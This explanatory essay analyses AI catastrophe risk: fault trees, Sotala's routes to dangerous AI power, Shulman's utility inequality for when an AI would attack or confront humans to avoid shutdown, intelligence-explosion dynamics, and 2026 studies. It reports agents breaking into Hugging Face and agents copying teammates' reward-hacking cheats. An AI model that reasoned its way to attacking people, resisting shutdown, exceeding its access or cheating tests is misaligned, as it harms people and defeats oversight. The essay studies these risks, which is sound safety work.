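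The two endings also cover a narrower range of possibilities than they may seem to. Both assume that AI soon takes over most AI research, that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that the United States and China are racing. They differ because of a single committee decision, so a reader who thinks AI research will be hard to automate has reason to doubt both.

Readers can also mistake a scenario for a firm prediction, and the title *AI 2027* made this easier. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were later, as they explained in a note added to the website in November 2025. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% over many later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably arrive after it.

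Vivid details make the mistake more tempting, because people sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it contains, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Other works that tell one story at length, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have the same problem.

### Planning for several futures

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, recommends scenario planning, which means testing plans against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. The group argues that forecasts about AI have been too unreliable to plan around. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance.

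Scenario planners start by choosing a few uncertain features of the future that would affect which plans work. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, considered AGI arriving in about 5 years, AGI arriving in about 20 years, and business as usual with no AGI soon. Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis combines the two sets into a grid of nine scenarios and suggests testing each plan in all of them.

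Combinations of features matter because one feature can change the importance of another. Considered alone, AGI in 20 years might seem better than AGI in 5, since people would have more time to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, people might prefer to get the benefits of AGI sooner.

The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well European competition law would work as AI develops, chose features that produced 486 combinations. They examined most features one at a time, so they could have missed effects that appear only in combination.

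Kilian and colleagues used 14 features, which produced 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. This made the problem manageable, but the scenarios now depend on the experts' judgment about which combinations are plausible, and scenario planning was supposed to make expert forecasts less important.

Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of 26 factors that affect the chance of catastrophe and the links between them. A planner can change one factor, such as the strength of safety regulation, and follow its effects through the diagram. The method only works if the links are right, and there has been no AI catastrophe to check them against.

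Convergence Analysis still wants forecasting, because few plans will work in every scenario and planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. But forecasters only need to answer the questions that would change the choice of plan.

Some plans are useful in all the scenarios. For example, Anthropic wants to develop better ways of measuring how safe AI systems are. If safety is easy, these measurements can confirm that a system is safe. If it is moderately hard, they can help developers find and fix dangerous systems. If it is too hard to solve, they may provide the evidence needed to convince other people.

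## How the map was built from fault trees and a lower bar for catastrophe

Sotala worked on his map of routes to catastrophe for about five years, starting with a survey of what others had written. During that time he dropped the requirement that a dangerous AI be able to take over the world, and began to ask how weak an AI could be and still have a reason to attack people.

### From a survey to a book chapter

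Sotala wrote the survey with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released it in 2013 as a technical report, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, with more than 250 references. It covers the reasons to think AGI is dangerous and then the proposed responses: measures society could take, external constraints on what an AI can do, and designs meant to make the AI itself safe.

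When Sotala announced the report, its abstract described the danger as "a catastrophic risk to humanity". *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the revised version published in *Physica Scripta* in 2015, refers instead to "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". The new wording covers disasters that most people would survive, and Sotala used it again to define catastrophe in his 2018 chapter.

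In 2016 he wrote three blog posts that drew on the survey to answer the chain objection. The first listed ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and the second, ways it could come to act on its own even if its makers tried to confine it.

In the third post, *AI risk model* (2016), Sotala asked whether there would be one powerful AI or several. In his diagram, only a few AIs exist, at least for a while, if the key insight is hard to find, AI needs more hardware than most groups can afford, or regulation works. Many AIs exist if takeoff is long and developers compete. Things may go well with few AIs if the developers take the time to give them human values, but with many, the careful developers may lose to faster ones. Sotala admitted that the diagram "makes a great number of assumptions" and omits important ones, and he asked readers which assumptions were the shakiest.

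A reader on LessWrong complained that the first two posts left out many things that had to happen, since an AGI trying to escape might crash or corrupt its own memory, as large software projects often do. In reply, Sotala asked whether the reader was assuming that only one AGI would ever try to escape, that nobody would release one on purpose, and that a confined AI could never end up in control. This is a fair answer to the objection about bugs, because many attempts could make up for a high failure rate, though only if people did not learn from the early failures.

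The same reader objected that the posts ignored what people would do to stop the AI. Sotala thought it was right to first work out what would happen if nobody intervened, and then look for the points that are easiest to correct. His routes are therefore ways that things could go wrong without a response, and we can't tell from a long list of them how many would remain open once people started closing them.

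Another reader pointed out that AI could cause human extinction without improving itself, being highly intelligent or controlling the world. A program that helped a terrorist design a virus might be enough. Sotala called this "an excellent point" and promised to discuss it. In the chapter he still focused mainly on AI advanced enough to count as AGI, but added that some of the dangerous skills could appear much earlier.

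Sotala posted an English summary of the chapter on 12 February 2018, before it was published. The chapter appeared in a collection that Yampolskiy edited, which some bibliographies date to 2019.

### Looking for ways to fail

Sotala begins the chapter with the "security mindset", a term from the security specialist Bruce Schneier. People with this mindset look at a system and ask how a determined attacker could break it. Sotala wants people working on AI safety to do the same, instead of settling for a plausible idea of how to do things right.

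Sotala thought that writers on AI risk, himself included, had not always made this clear, so critics could reject one premise and discard the whole analysis. A security specialist would find that odd, since a flaw in one burglar's plan does not make a bank vault safe. He responded by listing different ways a catastrophe could happen and checking whether the case for concern depends on premises that are easy to refute.

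The comparison with security is limited because banks know that burglars exist, while critics dispute, among other things, whether an AI would ever behave like an attacker.

Sotala knew of only one earlier attempt to set out the causes of an AI catastrophe systematically, Barrett and Baum's fault tree. The two projects influenced each other, so points on which they agree are not independently supported. Barrett and Baum took many of their proposed safety measures from a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, who both commented on a draft of the fault tree paper.

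### The six conditions of ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum called their model the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH). Its top event is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AND gate below this event joins two branches, each with three conditions that must all hold.

| Branch | Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes off and gains a decisive strategic advantage | Superintelligence from takeoff is possible | Humans may be unable to build an AI that can improve itself that far |
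| | Humans create a seed AI | No project succeeds, or review boards stop the risky ones |
| | Containment fails | Limits on self-improvement, confinement or other AIs hold it back |
| The superintelligence acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Developers get the goals right |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds may become cooperative by themselves |
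| | Nothing deters it | It decides that an attack is against its own interests |

The top of the model therefore consists of six conditions that must all hold, the same number as in Carlsmith's argument. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe would be about 26%, and at 50% each it would be under 2%. Refuting any one of the six would rule out catastrophe as the model defines it.

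The alternatives appear lower in the tree, for example under the OR gate for creating a seed AI, where the new designs include an AGI, a program that is good at AI research and little else, and a copy of part of the human brain. These alternatives make humans more likely to create a seed AI, but the catastrophe still cannot be more likely than the least likely of the other five conditions.

Barrett and Baum also divided attempts to make the AI's goals safe into three kinds: those that rely on mathematical proof, those that train the AI during takeoff, and any others. Each kind could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Since each of these five failures could occur before or during takeoff, this part of the tree has 30 endpoints.

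*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains that engineers can use a finished fault tree to estimate the probability of the top event and to find the tree's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that bring about that event. In ASI-PATH, every cut set has to satisfy all six conditions.

To help people choose between safety measures, Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with an influence diagram, which shows how decisions affect events. They included five measures: boards that review risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Arrows run from each measure to the events it could change. Review boards, for example, might be good at stopping a project to copy part of the brain, which could need a large dedicated team, but poor at stopping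 an AGI that emerged from networks already in use. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one.

A planner could compare the measures using a probability for each event and an estimate of each measure's effect. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They expected to revise their model, which they called "ASI-PATH 1.0", but thought it could already help people see where the main uncertainties were and which early events to watch for.

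Choosing between AND and OR gates is difficult even without numbers. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as an AI taking off *and* nobody containing the result. Only the second version fits their definition of containment, which is any measure that stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If the limits on takeoff have a 90% chance of failing and the containment of a superintelligence has an independent 30% chance of failing, the first version makes failure 93% likely and the second 27%.

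Most later work is no more quantitative. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, studies of catastrophic AI risk usually deal with uncertainty by telling a story or exploring several scenarios, and rarely state probabilities. Sotala's chapter, for example, includes diagrams with OR gates but does not estimate how likely any of the routes is.

### Lowering the bar

Sotala kept the two main branches of Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH and widened the first. They had considered only AIs that become superintelligent by improving themselves and then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala included any way an AI could become able to cause a catastrophe. Sotala's map doesn't require a seed AI or a superintelligence, so proof that recursive self-improvement is impossible would refute ASI-PATH but not the map.

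He also lowered the minimum for danger from a decisive strategic advantage to a major one. His reason was that an AI could destroy human civilization and be destroyed in the process, perhaps because the power stations it ran on would fail too. Such an AI would never have dominated the world, so it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, but the result would still plainly be a catastrophe.

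People can already have this kind of power. Sotala notes that whoever is authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence or complete control of the world.

An AI able to dominate the world could presumably also kill ten million people, so a major advantage must be at least as likely as a decisive one. Sotala thinks a major advantage is much more likely, which is plausible if damaging the world is easier than ruling it.

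The lower bar also weakens the conclusion. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 people alive today. Someone could accept everything Sotala argues about major advantages and still doubt that AI will cause human extinction. It therefore matters which kind of disaster an argument supports, because evidence that AI could kill ten million people is not evidence that it could kill everyone.

Sotala offers one connection between the two. A large disaster could produce what Bostrom and colleagues call global turbulence, in which institutions are under threat and countries find it harder to cooperate or plan ahead. In those conditions, another AI project might get out of control and do even more damage. The first AI could therefore contribute to a takeover even if people had shut it down.

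A lesser disaster could also make a greater one less likely. Carlsmith thought that early failures might prompt recalls, regulation or bans. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 5% if no lesser AI disaster happens first, and the chance of such a disaster is 20%. If the disaster raised the chance of a later takeover to 15%, the overall chance would be 7%. If it frightened governments into acting and lowered the chance to 2%, the overall chance would be 4.4%. Sotala is right that a lesser disaster *could* lead to a greater one, but that does not settle which response is more likely.

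### When an AI would attack

In the classic story, an AI waits until it can take over the world before turning on people. An AI with only a major advantage might lose, so Sotala had to explain why it would attack. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage, but people might deter a weaker one. Deterrence, the last condition in ASI-PATH, therefore matters much more for an AI with only a major advantage.

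Sotala took his answer from the researcher Carl Shulman. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to preserve themselves and gather resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, pointed out that these drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it, because such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to fight when it could cooperate.

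The model compares the value of attacking with the value of cooperating, both measured by how well they serve the AI's own goals. Economists call this measure utility, written U. If P is the chance of success as the AI sees it, a rational AI attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

The left side is the average result of attacking, weighted by the chances of winning and losing. If success is better than failure, the condition can be rearranged to give the lowest chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile:

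P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] ÷ [U(success) − U(failure)]

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and cooperation is worth 20. The AI attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. At 30%, attacking is worth 30 on average, which is better than the 20 from cooperating.

Now suppose the AI thinks there is a 75% chance that people will shut it down even if it cooperates. If being shut down is worth 0, cooperation is worth a quarter of 20, or 5, so the AI attacks if its chance of success is above 5%. Its strength and goals are the same as before, but it has much less to lose.

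An AI that attacks with a 6% chance of success will probably fail, but it could still start a pandemic or wreck power grids before people stopped it. The lower bar for catastrophe and the threshold for attack therefore belong together in Sotala's chapter, because an AI with little prospect of taking over the world may still have a reason to try, and a failed attempt could kill millions.

Shulman's inequality can support either this worry or his own more reassuring point, depending on how much the AI values cooperation. An AI with a 10% chance of winning leaves people alone if cooperation is worth 20 to it, but attacks if cooperation is worth only 5. A critic who finds Sotala's scenario unlikely can therefore trace the disagreement to the single question of how good a future a weak AI would expect if it cooperated.

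*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that runs for a long time. At each step, the AI earns a reward, and people shut it down with a fixed probability. It can instead confront them and take a one-time penalty, and if it wins, nobody can ever shut it down.

In this model, even a small risk of shutdown at each step greatly reduces the value of the AI's future. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and the AI values each step 1% less than the one before. If it is certain that nobody will ever shut it down, its future is worth 100. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, its future is worth about 50, and at 10% per step it is worth about 9. An AI facing the 1% risk and certain of winning would give up almost 50 in reward to escape it.

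This complicates the use of an off switch. Threatening to punish only AIs that attack makes failure worse for the AI, which discourages attacks. If failure were worth −100 in the first example, the AI would need a 60% chance of success. But routinely shutting down AIs that have done nothing wrong makes cooperation worse for the AI, which encourages attacks.

Shulman suggested making cooperation more attractive to AIs. If developers cannot build reliably safe AIs, they could build ones that are easy to satisfy, and people could promise to reward AIs that cooperate. If this raised the value of cooperation to 60, the AI in the first example would need better than a 60% chance of success. This approach would work badly with an AI that always wants more, because anything people could offer would be tiny compared with what it could take. The AI would also have to believe the promise.

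### What raises and lowers the threshold

Sotala lists many circumstances that could make an attack more or less likely. The table groups most of them by the part of Shulman's inequality they mainly affect.

| Part of the inequality | Makes an attack more likely | Makes an attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | The AI thinks it would probably win | The AI thinks it would probably lose |
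| Value of success | Its goals ignore people now alive; it can spare the infrastructure it needs, or rebuild it; automation means it needs few human workers | It values people now alive; it can only attack on a massive scale; its goals require little change to the world |
| Value of failure | It can hide; allies or a powerful organization protect it | It cannot move or hide; retaliation would cost it its allies or its organization |
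| Value of cooperation | It expects people to destroy it soon; a rival AI may win first | It is easy to satisfy |

Several of these depend on the weapon. A gun can be aimed at one person, while a pandemic threatens everyone. As long as an AI relies on the human economy for electricity and hardware, an attack that ruins the economy also hurts the AI. An attack therefore becomes worthwhile sooner if the AI can target its opponents more precisely. An AI that planned to replace most of the world's infrastructure anyway would have less reason to avoid damaging it.

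An AI with a major advantage might also aim for less than conquest, threatening limited damage to extort resources or push the world in a direction it preferred. Sotala thinks this is more likely if the AI has escaped and believes nobody can trace it, or if it controls an organization that people cannot attack without terrible collateral damage. It might also happen if more powerful AIs were already causing trouble, because the AI could hope that nobody would bother to retaliate against it.

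An AI's goals also affect how dangerous it is. An AI that cares about a single narrow aim might want to destroy civilization to remove any possible threat to that aim. One that wanted to maximize the happiness of people now alive would be much less willing to kill them. It might still seize power if it expected people to stand in its way, but it would need subtler methods and therefore more skill. In this case, an AI with better values would have to be more capable to become dangerous, but the danger would remain.

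All of this assumes that the AI acts rationally. Sotala thinks an AI, like a person, could be rational in some ways and irrational in others, and he lists irrationality as a factor that could make an attack either more or less likely. An AI might attack with no real chance of success or fail to attack when it could win. It might also gain from seeming irrational, because threatening someone who ignores threats achieves little. The inequality is therefore a poor reason to rely on an AI's good sense. Even a rational AI acts on its own estimate of P, and an overconfident one could attack when its real chance of success was close to zero.

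### The part left out

Sotala refers readers to Barrett and Baum for a model of the value claim, but they call their treatment of safe goals exploratory because researchers do not agree on what safe goals require. Sotala's 2016 diagram of one or several AIs included whether developers take the time to give their AIs human values, but his final map does not.

Sotala acknowledges that he could not leave values out entirely, because the threshold for attack depends on them. Thorstad is an extreme case. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because for him a successful robbery is worse than going without the money. Similarly, if a successful attack is worth 10 to an AI and cooperation is worth 20, with failure still at 0, no chance of success is high enough to justify an attack. An AI with these values could have every capability on Sotala's list and never choose to attack.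 It might still cause harm by accident, but Sotala sets that possibility aside too.

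## Four routes by which AI could gain dangerous power

An AI with a reason to attack people can do little harm if it lacks the means. Sotala's chapter describes four ways it could get them. A single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else, a population of AIs could outgrow the human economy, people could voluntarily hand over control a little at a time, or an AI could become good enough at one dangerous skill. In Sotala's diagram, any of the first three routes could bring a decisive advantage. The result might be only a major advantage if many AIs each received a smaller share of power, or if one AI had a single offensive skill.

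### One AI pulls ahead

Sotala divides individual takeoff into three processes, which would produce more AI, faster AI and smarter AI.

In a hardware overhang, computers become powerful enough to run a human-level mind before anyone knows how to program one. Once somebody finds the right algorithm, the AI can run as thousands or millions of copies on cheap hardware that is already available. Even if the copies were no smarter than people, their numbers would let them carry out coordinated operations on a huge scale. An overhang could also appear later, if the first AI needs so much hardware that only a few copies can run until programmers make it more efficient. Sotala's example is a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games on specialized graphics chips. A year later, another method got better results on an ordinary processor, with less training time.

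In a speed explosion, an AI that thinks at a human pace designs a faster computer and moves onto it. It then designs the next one in less time, and the cycle repeats until it reaches physical limits. The pace depends on how much of chip manufacturing can run without people. Good security might stop an AI from hacking into an automated factory, but Sotala points out that security would not help if the AI ran the factory legitimately or could buy its products.

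In the classic takeover story, an AI goes through an intelligence explosion, improving itself at a runaway pace. One objection is that intelligence cannot overcome some limits on prediction. Weather forecasters, for example, have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. Sotala accepts this, and agrees that an AI could not plan its whole conquest of the world in advance. But in most games, experts cannot calculate a winning strategy from the first move either, and they still beat novices because they respond better as the game goes on. He thinks human experts rely on recognizing patterns and imagining how a situation might develop, and that an AI could do both better, for instance by exploring many possibilities at once.

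Each process could start or strengthen the others. A smarter AI might find algorithms that let the same hardware run more copies, or run each copy faster. Faster AIs would find such algorithms sooner. Even if chip factories always need people, which would slow the speed explosion, an AI could still improve its software.

### When growth becomes explosive

The philosopher Toby Ord works through the mathematics of these feedback loops in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from an equation that economists often use:

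rate of improvement = k × A<sup>r</sup>

Here A is the AI's ability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, growth is exponential, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is more than 1, the curve rises so steeply that it reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

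Recent models derive r from two effects that make research harder: extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and the easiest ideas run out. The models treat total AI research labor as computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, so doubling efficiency doubles the labor. If λ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then r = 1 + λ − β. With fixed computing power, AI labor explodes in the model whenever λ is larger than β. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give r = 1.2 and a singularity, while swapping the two values gives r = 0.8 and no explosion. Ord notes that an explosion in the amount of AI labor is not the same as an explosion in intelligence.

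His main criticism is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when it happens in rounds that each take time. Training a new model, for example, can take months. Suppose ability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of the current ability. Over four rounds, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The continuous version would reach infinity by the end of the first round. With separate rounds, ability is always finite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

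A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. The computers would reach infinite speed after four years.

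Ord thinks the length of each round is highly unlikely to shrink toward zero. Finding better ways to train a model takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Some changes to the software around a model take only seconds, but they affect a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, computers would be 64 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast.

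This is less reassuring than it sounds, because from then on their speed would double every month, about a 4,000-fold increase each year. Ord stresses that much slower growth could also be dangerous. If AI progress only sped up tenfold, with no explosion, a decade of advances would arrive every year. He expects the speed-up to help those building more powerful systems more than those trying to make them safe, and to leave society little time to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Sotala's route requires only that people cannot react in time, so proof that a singularity is impossible would not rule it out.

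Measurements may not show whether AI is heading for a singularity. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the figures would fit a curve that never reaches a singularity, though many people would suspect one. Growth could also stop early, for lack of training data or because a particular kind of chip or algorithm has reached its limit, and this might leave AI far short of the greatest possible intelligence.

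### How much AI research agents do now

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company also reported that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

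The agents also succeed more often. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the company's estimates of how many research tasks agents complete without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes, so the rates may not apply to everything researchers ask for.

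Rates like these do not translate directly into faster progress, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If agents did half the work of AI research a hundred times as fast and the other half took as long as before, research would go about twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they would have to speed up more than 90% of the work.

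OpenAI's data suggest where the slow parts are. Very little of its agents' output was high-level planning. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents by November, but the company still described people as central to AI development.

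Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day. When their own AI reviewers found problems, the agents mostly added caveats, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

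Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known skeptics of rapid self-improvement. Their results show what particular agents could do in 2026, and a weakness in judgment may not last long if success rates on shorter tasks can double in seven months. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

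Even agents with excellent judgment would need computers to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their model, extra researchers can, so AI labor could keep speeding up research, but in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models, they cannot, and an explosion based on software alone would stall. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, adds that a million simulated researchers may be of limited use if they have to wait for each other's results. Depending on how strict this bottleneck is, it could slow an explosion or prevent one.

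OpenAI also describes computing power as a limit on its research. That makes the original hardware overhang, in which plenty of cheap chips are available before the right program exists, look less likely. The later version, in which greater efficiency suddenly lets the same chips run many more copies of an AI, is still plausible.

For now, people can interrupt the loop. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for training runs of that class fell by 59% in a week. But researchers used the freed machines for other work, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Pausing work on one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory's overall research.

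*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a split between observers who think the use of AI in AI research is the beginning of the self-improvement loop and those who see it as an ordinary use of better tools. The 2026 figures are much better evidence of a speed-up that is already happening than of a runaway one. They provide even less evidence about whether a single AI would benefit, because many AIs and many people share in the work.

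### A population of AIs

The researcher J. Storrs Hall, whom Sotala cites, doubted that one AI could outgrow everyone by itself, because the rest of the economy would be improving software at the same time. He thought the AI would do better to specialize in what it did best and buy everything else. Magnus Vinding similarly argued in 2016 that much of what looks like an individual's intelligence comes from access to other people's knowledge and goods, so the easiest way for an AI to match human abilities might be to join human society and trade peacefully.

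Hall thought this peaceful arrangement could still end in a hard takeoff. AIs that think faster than people can also share ideas with each other faster. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would experience a one-day wait for an answer as more than three months, so it would rather work with another AI that replied immediately. Once enough AIs had joined the network, they would always gain more from dealing with each other than with people, and their economy could grow at its own speed. Hall suggested that it might grow from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months.

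The weak point is the claim that AIs would always do better without us. A trading partner's value depends on what it owns as well as how fast it responds. As long as people own the power stations and chip factories, AIs have to trade with them, however slow people are. Hall's AIs would have to acquire these facilities, or be given them, before their economy could grow independently.

The starting size no longer seems far-fetched. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, mostly AIs. At OpenAI, the hours worked by agents more than tripled relative to human hours between June and mid-August, faster than Hall's rate. But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour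 of a person's, and a few months of growth from a low starting point may not continue for a decade. These agents also work for companies, on tasks that people give them, and do not trade on their own behalf.

We know more about how groups of agents influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code designed only to pass, which the instructions prohibited.

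In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, teams could see a record of their members' code submissions. When the record showed that the tests had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

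Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, with one cheater per network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. After one round, 11% of agents were cheating on the first problem, and three rounds later 30% were. Warnings from honest agents kept the figure at 12%. In smaller teams that had not seen the cheat accepted, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

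The results varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

These experiments are weak evidence for collective takeoff because they do not involve trade, growth or competition with people. They are more relevant to the value claim. A population of AIs could adopt bad behavior that none of its members would show when developers tested them alone. The cheating was also fragile. When agents in the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In another experiment, cheating mostly failed to carry over when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.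 The agents seem to have copied what was in front of them without acquiring a lasting preference for cheating.

### Power shifts gradually

Sotala's gradual route begins with the pressure on companies to automate. As machines take over simpler tasks, the remaining jobs need more flexibility than simple programs have. Those jobs make up a growing share of costs, so companies have increasingly more to gain from general AI that can do them, and from letting it make decisions. In Sotala's scenario, people know that relying on AIs is risky, but they have built too much around them to stop, and the arrangement is profitable and pleasant while it lasts.

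Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument most fully in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AIs can fill most of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to push for weaker laws, which would make further automation easier. People could permanently lose their influence even if no AI planned to take over.

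On this account, each AI may do what its owner wants, so the argument doesn't rely on Sotala's version of the value claim. The conflict of values is between people and the institutions that no longer depend on them.

People might be able to stop this process, since they would still have votes and property and could use AI advisers to notice the problem and correct it. It is less clear that they would, because they would have to act together. A company or country that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

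The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), describes a different kind of gradual disaster. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- **Decisive:** the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline.
- **Accumulative:** the danger is a series of smaller disruptions that slowly weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

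The accumulative hypothesis involves disruptions that people usually treat as AI ethics problems, including manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and the displacement of workers. A country whose citizens had lost trust in its government, news and banks might not survive a shock it could once have handled, and the failure of one system could bring down others. Kasirzadeh thinks the usual division between existential and social risks has led people to neglect the relationship between them. The decisive hypothesis also leaves out this relationship, even though a takeover would be easier in a society that smaller harms had already weakened.

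In Kulveit's and Sotala's versions, AI ends up running society. Kasirzadeh's version is a separate way to reach a catastrophe, because it doesn't require any AI to gain power.

Her hypothesis is hard to test. She leaves it to other work to determine how much damage society could take, so it is unclear what we should expect to see if she is right. Ten years of serious but survivable harm could mean that society is weakening or that it is coping. Societies also repair themselves, so the harms would have to accumulate faster than people could respond. Finally, the collapse has to be permanent, a much higher standard than Sotala's ten million deaths.

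Toby Ord's definition rules out the idea, because he holds that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". But the two views are closer than this suggests. The triggering event in Kasirzadeh's story could be Ord's decisive moment, and the earlier damage would explain why it was decisive. Bales (2025) developed a related account with different evidence and regards it as complementary to Kasirzadeh's.

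Evidence from 2026 shows how quickly a company can come to depend on AI agents. According to OpenAI, its legal, finance and recruiting departments switched to using its agent, Codex, for most of their AI work around April. The typical research employee used 56 times as much AI output in June as in the previous November, and the typical customer support employee 32 times as much. But OpenAI is not a typical employer, and a company can use AI heavily without giving up control. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decide which systems to release. The share of decisions that people hand over to AI would measure this route better than the amount of AI they use.

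### Whether slow growth keeps power spread out

Many people expect gradual progress to protect us from domination by a single AI. In 2019, Kokotajlo summarized their view before arguing against it. They say that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that one project is very unlikely to innovate more than the rest of the world combined. They therefore expect AI to spread through trade and theft, as industrial technology did, with many groups close behind the leader and ready to unite against it.

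He replied with the argument from historical cases that he later abandoned because of a mistake. Even at the time, he called it at best one argument among many. Its failure does not show that his opponents were right.

Ord's analysis offers a different reason to doubt them. If two projects stay three months apart while progress becomes ten times as fast, the leader's advantage in ability grows to the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A steady tenfold speed-up could therefore help one project dominate without any sudden jump.

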